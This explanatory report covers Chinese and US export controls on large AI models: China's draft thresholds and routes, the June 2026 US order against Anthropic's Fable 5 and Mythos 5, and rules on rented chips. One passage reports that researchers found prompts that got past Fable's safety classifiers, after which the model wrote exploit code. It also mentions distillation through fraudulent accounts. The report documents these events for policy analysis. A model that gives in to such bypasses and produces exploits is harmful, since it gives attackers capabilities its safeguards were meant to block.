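One item on the draft list covers the core technology of large models. A company would need a licence to export that technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

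- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on certain measures when the company exports it.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, the architecture, and methods for making training or serving more efficient. So a company that keeps its weights at home and sends only the training code abroad could still need a licence.

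The compute test uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, but has little effect for now. ChinaTalk, relying on estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached that threshold by 20 October and that the largest had used about 2×10^25 operations. The ministry hasn't explained in its published answers which operations to count, so a developer near the threshold would have the same doubt about synthetic data as in California.

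Four Chinese models had passed the parameter test by then: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Alibaba announced in September that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

The two tests give such different results because many Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on each token. Suppose Heron, an invented company in Hangzhou, trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for any one token, on 30 trillion tokens. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so training took 1.8×10^25 operations, less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Heron would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach it.

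Heron's model meets the 2-trillion-parameter threshold if regulators count all its parameters, but reaches only 5% of it if they count active parameters alone. ChinaTalk assumes that the total counts. This is the natural reading, since a threshold of 2 trillion active parameters would probably cover no current Chinese model, but the ministry hasn't specified in its answers which count applies. A developer could stay below the threshold by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, which ChinaTalk regards as a weakness of the rule.

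The ranking test is the hardest to apply because the draft names no ranking body and existing rankings often disagree. A model meets the test if it reaches the global top ten in public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations, Chinese or foreign, or by large industrial platforms. The measures include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, but others may also count. If the American service OpenRouter counts as a large platform, several Chinese models probably meet the test through usage alone, since Chinese models handled most of the tokens it processed by mid-2026.

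A model's ranking can also change between contract and delivery. Suppose a smaller Heron model is twelfth on a well-known coding test when Heron signs a contract in March, and ninth when Heron is ready to deliver in June. Heron would then need a licence it didn't need in March, even if the model hadn't changed. Heron should keep dated copies of the main rankings and make its contracts conditional on getting a licence.

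A model that meets none of the three tests may still fall under another item. Akin lists restrictions on AI that exceeds specified performance thresholds in finding software vulnerabilities, translating between Chinese and ethnic minority languages, or acting as an agent that plans tasks and uses tools. A general-purpose model may do all of these, so its developer has to test what it can do as well as measure its size.

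### Models trained on core or important data

The draft has separate rules for models trained on sensitive Chinese data. A company could not export a model that it offers as a service if the model was trained on "core data", the most sensitive class under China's Data Security Law. If the model was trained on "important data", the company would need a licence to export it. China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked.

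These rules apply even if the data never leave China. If Heron trained a model on important data in Hangzhou and sent only the weights to a customer in Dubai, it could need a licence for the weights. A model can also be restricted for its size or ranking even if it was not trained on important data. The Straits Times describes the size and ranking tests as though they applied only to models trained on such data, but Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both treat them as separate.

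Important data have two exceptions. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The other applies if four conditions are met: important data make up no more than 0.1% of the data the developer used, they have not substantially improved the ability to research and develop core technologies in the field concerned, the developer has taken the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the important data in its output.

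If the share is measured in tokens, Heron could have used up to 30 billion tokens of important data among its 30 trillion. Even a small set of specialised documents could improve a model considerably in one field, so the condition about research ability may matter more than the percentage. Heron could check the condition about output with the kind of memorisation test that the Munich court used for song lyrics.

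The exceptions lift only the rule on important data. They don't change how a model trained on core data is treated, and Heron's large model would still be restricted because it has 2.4 trillion parameters.

### One model by each route

The ministry has explained how the list would apply to companies that offer models abroad. The basic test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Suppose the list has taken effect as drafted and Heron wants customers in Europe for its large model.

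If Heron runs the model in Hangzhou and a firm in Munich sends it requests through an API, the service is outside the controls on exporting large models, because the customer gets no weights or source code. The same is true of an app, a website or software offered as a service. If Heron's engineers also sent the customer restricted technical documents to help with the integration, that could itself be an export.

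The ministry also excludes light versions that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. This exclusion is harder to derive from its basic test, because the light version's weights do leave China. The most likely explanation is that a small, compressed model doesn't contain the technology China wants to control, but the ministry hasn't said how small a model must be to qualify. A model with 3 billion parameters on a phone in Madrid should qualify. A compressed copy of Heron's whole 2.4-trillion-parameter model, running on a rack of servers in a customer's office, would be very unlikely to qualify, even if Heron called it a light version.

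If the bank in Frankfurt wants a copy of Heron's model on its own machines, Heron needs an export licence. This is true even though Heron keeps the intellectual property and the bank may only use the model, because licensing technology can be an export, just as selling it can.

Heron would also need a licence to install the model in its own data centre in Frankfurt, but it could qualify for an "automatic" one. The ministry regards the risk in such cases as relatively controllable. Heron would still have to apply, though the ministry promises that exports can proceed more or less as soon as a company reports them.

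Publishing the weights for anyone to download also qualifies for an automatic licence, and once they are public, the controls no longer apply to them. Under the draft, a company can therefore release a model to everyone more easily than it can give a copy to one customer. If Heron keeps the model closed, it needs an ordinary licence before it gives the bank a copy. If it publishes the weights under an automatic licence, it can give the bank the same copy that day without a further licence.

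The exclusion covers only what the company published. Chinese developers usually release weights but keep back their training code and data pipelines, as ChinaTalk points out. Heron would still need a licence to export the code or pipelines if they counted as core technology. The exclusion also would not cover a version that Heron had fine-tuned privately for the bank.

The table compares the proposed rules with the registration duty that already applies. The ministry's answers about routes concern the list once it is in force, so the last column is partly inference.

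| What Heron does with its large model | Under the draft list | Registration since 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| Serves foreign users from China | Outside the controls | Probably not needed |
| Puts a light version on users' devices abroad | Outside the controls, but "light" is undefined | Unclear |
| Installs it on its own servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic | Unclear; safer to register |
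| Gives a foreign customer a private copy | Ordinary licence | Needed |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence | Probably needed |
| Passes on weights that are already public | Outside the controls | Probably not needed |

The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* interprets both parts of the announcement as covering transfers of technology, not the sale of services. This is more sensible than arguing that selling API access already requires registration because the customer abroad is using technology located in China. Under that interpretation, a company would have to register every foreign chatbot account.

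Whether the rules cover Heron's own data centre is less clear. If Heron copies the weights there itself, it has not sold or licensed them to anyone or come under foreign control, so none of the first three triggers clearly applies. But exporters also have to describe on the form any export they make without a contract, which suggests that the ministry expects some exporters to register transfers of this kind.

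The ministry's answers exclude API access to "restricted" models, but they don't address models trained on core data, which would be prohibited. The same reasoning ought to apply, since no technology moves in either case. Yet the draft defines the prohibited model partly by its developer offering it as a service, so the developer should ask before selling foreign users access to it. The developer may also have separate duties for serving the public inside China.

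### Servers that belong to someone else

Many companies rent servers abroad instead of building data centres. The ministry's promise of an automatic licence covers a company's "own" cloud overseas and similar cases in which the risk is relatively controllable. It is unclear whether Heron's case would be similar enough if it rented machines in Ireland from an American cloud company.

Heron's best argument would be that it used confidential computing and kept the keys in Hangzhou. The cloud company's staff would then find it very hard to copy the weights, and the risk might be little higher than in Heron's own building. A managed service would be much harder to defend, because a foreign company would have a working copy. Heron would probably need an ordinary licence for that unless it had already published the weights.

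US limits on advanced chips give Chinese companies a reason to train models on rented computers in other countries. Suppose Heron trains its next model in a Malaysian data centre owned by a local firm. The weights are created in Malaysia and have never been in China, so Heron can argue that it didn't transfer them out of China.

But Heron's engineers in Hangzhou had to send the architecture and the training code to Malaysia first, and those may be core technology. That depends on the model, which doesn't exist yet when the code is sent. It has used no compute and has no ranking, but its planned number of parameters is already known, so a plan for 3 trillion might be enough to make the code restricted.

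Under the draft, the ministry would grant automatic licences for joint research and development that uses resources abroad. That might help if Heron worked with a Malaysian university, but renting a Malaysian company's machines probably doesn't count as joint research. The draft would also give easier treatment to a Chinese company that builds and runs its own computing centre overseas, but not to one that rents.

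Heron could lose its best argument if its engineers copied the weights to Hangzhou, trained them further and sent the improved version back to Malaysia, because that last step would plainly move technology out of China.

### Corporate groups and foreign buyers

Suppose Heron has a subsidiary in Singapore whose engineers work on the same code as their colleagues in Hangzhou. The Singapore engineers may receive new code every day without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests that the form's question about exports without a contract may be meant to cover both this kind of sharing and open release, but the ministry has not confirmed this.

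The basic test suggests that source code sent to a subsidiary in Singapore is subject to control, because it has left China even if the parent owns every share. Registering each update would make little sense, so Heron would need a way to register a continuing arrangement. It would also have to ask whether the controls cover engineers in Singapore who log in to a server in Hangzhou and read the code there. They take no files, but unlike API customers, they can see how the model works.

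A change of ownership can bring a company under the registration duty even if its code stays where it is. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that had developed AI agents in China and then moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal, and the parties later had to reverse it. ChinaTalk interprets the third trigger as a response to that case. In its view, the authorities could now use export control to stop such a sale, even if the company had moved its legal home abroad.

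It is less clear how much foreign investment amounts to "actual control". The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority investments among the open questions. If an American fund bought 20% of Heron and took no part in running it, Heron would presumably not have to register. Heron's case for not registering would be weaker if the fund could veto the budget and choose the chief executive.

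### The first registrations

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registrations and the procedures for publishing models openly and licensing them for use abroad. Many readers saw this described as an approval, for instance in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) or Reuters' *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*.

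"Registration" is the more accurate word, because the licences proposed in the draft did not exist yet and MiniMax said only that it had registered. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, the company said it had registered for the open release and overseas licensing of some recent models and some it was about to release. Exame notes that the state-media account named no model versions or destination countries. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters.

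The two cases still suggest that a company should register before an open release, and that the process can take less than a week. They also suggest that companies interpret the list broadly. ChinaTalk counted four models above 2 trillion parameters, none of them from DeepSeek or MiniMax, and no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations. The two companies may have relied on the ranking test or another item, had a larger model on the way, or registered as a precaution.

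They are weaker evidence of how the licensing system will work. Both companies are well known for open models, which the ministry has promised to treat generously. A small company that wants to give closed weights to a foreign bank can't assume its application will go as smoothly.

The ministries began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies before releasing it, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Two Beijing lawyers quoted there say the ministries adopted several of the companies' suggestions and changed some of the AI items as the industry developed. The ministry also invites companies to consult it if they have trouble registering, so Heron can ask about its Irish servers without waiting for the final list.

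### Security or a competitive advantage

The Ministry of Commerce justifies the AI items mainly on security grounds. A spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* warned that AI which writes and alters malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and might fall into the hands of non-state groups. The ministry also wants to keep AI under human control. It says the revision is routine and isn't directed at any country, and promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced.

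Critics think China mostly wants to keep valuable technology under its control. The Indian Express column points to the items on chip design and on clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, which it describes as economically valuable but no use to a criminal. It also argues that leaving companies free to sell API access is strategic, because foreign API customers keep depending on the Chinese company in a way that customers who hold the weights don't. According to the column, China can now slow or stop the flow of its technology whenever it chooses, even if it lets nearly everything through today.

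The ranking test supports the critics' view. A model could need a licence because it ranked tenth in the world for safety or for low training cost, qualities that make it valuable but not dangerous. The ban on exporting tools that generate malicious code, however, is what one would expect from a government worried about attacks.

Open release fits neither explanation well. A government worried mainly about misuse would hardly make publication one of the easiest routes abroad, because nobody can recall published weights. Nor would a government that mainly wanted to keep its best technology at home, because foreign competitors can download the weights too. Chinese companies have won many of their foreign users through open models, and the ministry may not want to damage that success. The ministry may also see no conflict between security and competition. ChinaTalk cites a 2020 speech in which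 Xi Jinping described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security.

A foreign business that builds on Chinese models has to plan for access becoming harder. If a firm in Munich has already downloaded Heron's published weights, the draft gives China no control over that copy, but the firm cannot be sure it will be able to download Heron's next model. An API customer is more exposed because it has no copy to use if Heron stops the service.

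## Offering a US model abroad: when access is treated as export

China's draft leaves Heron free to answer foreign customers from its servers in Hangzhou. American export law was much the same until June 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports with both civilian and military uses, controls goods, software and technology. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that letting someone abroad use software on a remote server is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. It reasoned that a company providing computing capacity is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website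 in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### The 2025 rule on weights

The first US control on AI models followed the same logic. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips but also created an export classification, 4E091. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, and BIS would normally have refused one for countries outside a short list of allies, according to the National Law Review. But the rule controlled copies of the weights, so an American company that kept them in the United States could still serve users abroad.

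In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although many people called the announcement a rescission. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that BIS also removed the companion rule on weights trained abroad with US chips.

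This helps Tarn, whose training total is very close to 10^26 operations. If Tarn trained its model on American chips, it no longer has to work out whether that rule covers the copy it wants to send to Ireland.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, but gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. In April, it had released Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners. An article on Mondaq wrongly gives April as the release date of Mythos 5, while the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) distinguishes the two models.

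Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests they flag as dangerous. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found prompts that got past them. In response, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the findings.

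The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for any export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere, even those in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

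Lawyers call this kind of order an "is-informed" letter. BIS can tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports without publishing a rule. BIS had used such a letter in April 2025 to require licences for exports of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and its stock-market filing was the only public record of the letter.

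A second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not address exemptions for Fable. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable began to return the next day, with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often.

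The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could approve the organisations that used it. After 30 June, the June licence requirement applied to neither model. But Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government on access for other American and international partners. A foreign partner still waiting in July seems to have had no licence to apply for and to have needed Anthropic and the government to agree on its access.

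### What crosses the border when a user gets an answer

When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable a question, only the question and the answer cross the border. If this exchange is an export, the government has to identify what was exported.

The technology being exported could be the model itself. The statute defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use goods, software or other technology. Weights might fit that description, but the lawyer never receives them, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter does not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos is necessary. The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations do list "models" among the forms technology can take, but that word has been there since at least 1996 and is very unlikely to have been meant to cover chatbots.

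In some cases, the model's answer is a better candidate for what is being exported. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, in Homeland Security Newswire, says that an AI model's output can itself be export-controlled technology, depending on the exchange. If Fable gave someone in Toronto detailed instructions for making a controlled missile part, sending that text might be an export, much as emailing a blueprint would be. But Fable also drafts contracts and corrects grammar, so this theory supports requiring a licence for a few answers and gives no obvious reason to require one for all of them.

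The letter in effect treated access as the export. This theory fits the order best, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with the three advisory opinions. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access to controlled items, but Congress had not passed it by mid-November. Critics infer from the bill that BIS lacked this power in June. An agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it thinks it already has, so the bill alone is weak evidence, but together with the opinions it makes the critics' case fairly strong.

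The letter relied on two provisions, but neither establishes that access to a service is an export. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies, so the government still has to show that technology moved. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It applies to items already "subject to" the regulations and doesn't specify how access to a service becomes such an item.

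Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. It also offers a narrower reading, that BIS was concerned only with the models' offensive output and did not claim authority over AI models generally. That reading would be easier to defend, but the order stopped people from using the models for any purpose.

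Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026) and asked the judge to vacate the order. It argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its own lawyers. The court therefore never ruled on whether the government had the authority to issue the order.

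The next challenger may find it difficult to get a court ruling. Cremean (2025), in a Berkeley law journal, expects courts to uphold agencies' decisions on exports, and the 2018 Act exempts those decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs notice and judicial review. A claim that BIS exceeded its statutory authority has the best chance, because a judge could accept it without questioning the security concern. But the June order lasted 18 days, and a similar one could end before any court rules.

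### The security case and the objections to it

The government gave no public explanation at the time, so its reasons have to be inferred. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model. Fable contains the same underlying model, and only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. If Amazon had found part of a much larger gap in those safeguards, each day of delay would have given foreign intelligence services time to use it. A letter can take effect within hours, while an ordinary rule may take months. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say the aim was to keep Mythos from the Chinese government.

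Anthropic answers that the technique revealed nothing special. In its tests, less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company has an interest in this result, but anyone who has the report could repeat the tests. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

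This is a good reply to Amazon's report but less reassuring about the next one, because Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably one day find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities.

Even if the concern was justified, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address it. A bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy, and the spy can borrow an American's account. The new classifier applies to users of every nationality. Controlling who gets access makes more sense for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, but the government can do that by approving particular organisations, as it did in the second letter.

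How the government made the decision drew separate criticism. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required. Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that House members from both parties wrote to the administration on 18 June to ask for its reasons and whether other companies should expect the same treatment. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set by statute and based on technical facts. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at such short notice, so with more notice it might have kept the models running for Americans.

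Foreign customers lost a service for reasons they couldn't have found in any regulation. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies and the economies that depend on them would be harmed if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order showed the government's own programme for exporting American AI no longer mattered to its decision makers. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) also raises a commercial concern, because the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI assume worldwide use of their best models. The order reportedly renewed efforts in other countries to rely less on American technology, which suggests that customers took the risk seriously even though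 Fable was back within three weeks.

### Foreign employees and foreign users in America

US export law has long treated some events inside the country as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague from India, this counts as an export to India, or a "deemed export". This is why an export order could bar Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing a model in their own office.

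The order may have hindered the repair it was meant to bring about, because some of the people best able to improve Fable's safeguards could have been foreign employees. The letter of 26 June restored their access to Mythos, but they apparently did not regain access to Fable until the controls ended four days later.

It is also unclear who counted as foreign. In the export regulations, "foreign person" excludes US permanent residents, but Anthropic's statement refers to "foreign nationals", which ordinarily includes them. It is unclear, too, whether the order covered Americans abroad. Anthropic describes an order covering foreign nationals, but Homeland Security Newswire describes a licence requirement for all destinations, under which an American in Munich would also have lost access. The government did not publish the letter, so outsiders can't check either point.

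A laboratory has to think about foreign employees even when no such order is in force. Before release, it may test whether a model helps people make chemical weapons or break into networks, and the model's answers may contain controlled information that the tester would then see. The laboratory should decide beforehand who may run these tests and read the transcripts.

Homeland Security Newswire, citing The Information, reports that US officials considered barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, but left this out of an executive order of 2 June because the industry objected. A national security memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic letter was more accommodating. It directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, and mentioned help with vetting the companies' staff.

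Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. This may not be enough for business accounts. If an engineering firm in Boston has 40 employees who use Fable through one account, and five of them are foreign persons, Anthropic sees only one American customer. Unless the firm checks its own staff, Anthropic would still have to cut off all 40 or risk a violation. Better records would make another order less disruptive, but the government might also be more willing to issue one if Americans kept their access.

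### Voluntary review and the November rule

The executive order of 2 June had set up a framework for developers to give the government access to advanced models before release, for a review of up to 30 days. By its terms, the order creates no mandatory licence. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the review can be when the government has since used export controls against a developer. Anthropic received the letter even though it had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and a developer that refused to cooperate would presumably expect worse treatment.

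Other companies seem to have reached the same conclusion. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners after the administration asked it to stagger the launch, Mondaq reports. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them, and wants rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Until such rules exist, companies have no published test for deciding when a model is too capable to offer abroad. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria in a temporary export classification, which would at least let developers check a model before launch.

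*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the November rule as covering remote access to chips and servers. The law firms' summaries mention no general licence for access to finished models. The June theory therefore still hasn't been published as a rule, and no court has rejected it. WilmerHale has similar doubts about whether BIS had the authority to regulate remote access to chips without a new statute.

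The November rule could still affect some model services indirectly. It covers large amounts of computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" companies with headquarters in China. WilmerHale warns that hardware suppliers may have to consider a permitted customer's own clients if that customer trains or provides AI models for a Chinese company. An American laboratory that serves a big Chinese-owned customer from a data centre in Malaysia should therefore check the rule, even though the customer has no direct access to the chips.

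### Chinese-owned customers in Singapore

Otherwise the government mostly lets developers decide which foreign customers to accept. According to the Atlantic Council, the Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. But that list restricts what the Pentagon buys, and export law did not stop the subsidiaries from buying AI services.

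Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong, but its terms forbid distillation. OpenAI restricts access in mainland China and Hong Kong, but accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it says it can enforce its protections. Anthropic also limits access in mainland China and Hong Kong, and has reportedly acted against China-based distillation that ran through Singapore subsidiaries.

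Suppose Heron's Singapore subsidiary applies for an account. If the developer checks only the address, it will accept the subsidiary, which can then forward every answer to Hangzhou. Checking ownership lets the developer refuse, but it also means turning away a Singapore office that only wants help with payroll. Ownership is also harder to check, since a company can buy through a reseller or an affiliate with an unfamiliar name.

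Some customers lie about who they are. In a letter to a US Senate committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude to distil it. That is about 1,160 exchanges per account, which over several weeks might look like ordinary heavy use. OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba in June, also over suspected distillation. A ban on Chinese-owned customers wouldn't stop anyone who had hidden their identity, so a developer also has to look for accounts that behave alike.

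The Atlantic Council argues that lists of named companies and countries will always be out of date because firms can set up new subsidiaries faster than governments can list them. It wants sellers to find out who ultimately owns their customers, including those who buy through resellers. This seems sensible for large accounts, but checking every subscriber would require developers to collect a lot of personal information and would probably catch few of the intended targets.

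### The American and Chinese lines compared

China and the United States both want to control who benefits from their best models, but different acts trigger their controls. The table compares China's draft list, as it applies to a model large enough to be restricted, with US law as of December 2026 and with a letter worded like the one of 12 June. Some entries are inferences because neither government has explained every case.

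| What the developer does | China's draft | United States without a letter | United States under a June-style letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers foreign users from home | Outside the controls | No licence, if the advisory opinions still hold | Licence |
| Lets a foreign employee use the model at home | Apparently outside the controls | Depends on whether the employee sees controlled technology | Licence |
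| Gives a foreign customer a private copy | Ordinary licence | No special rule on weights since 19 November, though bans on certain users and uses remain | Licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence | Generally no licence | Probably a licence |

China's approach suits a government that is worried about losing technology. A foreign customer who uses Heron's API learns little about how to build the model, so China can let Heron sell access abroad. In June, the US government was worried about what people could do with a model, and someone can use an API to look for vulnerabilities without having the weights. An access control makes more sense if the danger is misuse, but it also cuts off far more users who would do no harm.

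A Chinese company can compare its model with published thresholds, even if the ranking test is vague, whereas an American company had nothing comparable before 12 June. But the American order lasted less than three weeks, while China's list would apply until the ministries changed it.

Baker McKenzie's *Thought for the Week*, written before China published its draft, described the US and China as moving in a similar direction and expected China to keep good models open but restrict the most advanced. The draft partly supports this, but the US has since moved the other way by dropping its only specific control on model weights.

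A foreign customer's access can depend on both the Chinese and US governments. Suppose Heron licenses its closed model to a host in Oregon, and a firm in Munich uses the hosted model through an API. Under the draft, Heron needs a Chinese licence to send the weights to Oregon. Once the weights are there, US export law generally applies to them, as it does to other goods and technology in the country, regardless of origin. If BIS used its June theory again, it could order the host to stop serving the Munich firm.

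## Showing whether rented computers trained or served a model

The host in Oregon knows which model it runs for the firm in Munich, but a cloud company that only rents out chips usually knows much less. It can see the customer's name, the number of machines, and how much electricity and network traffic they use, but the customer chooses the software. The same 10,000 chips could spend two months training a new model or answering questions with an old one. Some American rules and proposals treat a foreign customer's training run differently from ordinary use, and the European and Californian thresholds count training but not serving. So someone may have to show afterwards which took place.

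### American rules on rented computing power

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) made the most direct attempt to single out training. It proposed that American companies renting out computing infrastructure identify their foreign customers and report any deal in which a foreign person would train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* gives the department's example of a foreign corporation agreeing to train a large model on an American provider's machines. The provider would have had to report the deal only if the model met technical conditions the department planned to publish later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the definition could have covered every sufficiently large model.

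The duty to report training runs rested on the 2023 order that President Trump later revoked. The department does not appear to have adopted the proposal, so cloud companies probably don't have this duty now.

In May 2025 the department relied on existing export law instead. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns chip suppliers that they may need a licence if they know a foreign cloud company will use the chips to train models for a party headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to a cloud company that uses chips it already has for such training, and to any American who helps with it. In each case, the licence requirement also depends on knowing that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

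A footnote defines training as feeding large amounts of data into a model while using optimisation algorithms to evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. That definition covers pre-training and fine-tuning, and very probably reinforcement learning, but not ordinary serving. A cloud company can't avoid the requirement by not asking questions, because BIS forbids companies to "self-blind". BIS doesn't appear to have withdrawn the statement, though a newer rule now matters more for large clusters.

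That rule, which BIS released on 16 November 2026, mostly doesn't distinguish between training and serving. WilmerHale explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in the restricted countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. If each chip performs 4×10^14 operations a second, 750 of them would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations. The rule therefore covers clusters far too small to train a frontier model quickly, and it applies even if the customer only runs a chatbot on them.

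What the customer does with the chips still matters in some cases. The rule exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, but not if the system generates new content. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that another passage of the rule seems to end this exemption after 90 days. Because the rule also takes account of a customer's own clients, a data centre in Malaysia that rents 2,000 chips to a Singapore firm must know whether the firm is training a model for Heron. If the data centre won't give its chip supplier enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

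Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect immediately, but both law firms date it from publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Data centres that already provide this much power to restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence. If the rule took effect on 19 November, when BIS removed the old control on weights, the 90 days end on 17 February 2027.

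Congress may go further. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported. Senator McCormick's office (2025) justified the Senate version by citing "bad actors" who train models on remotely accessed chips. The bill isn't limited to training, though, because BIS would decide which items and uses to control (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026).

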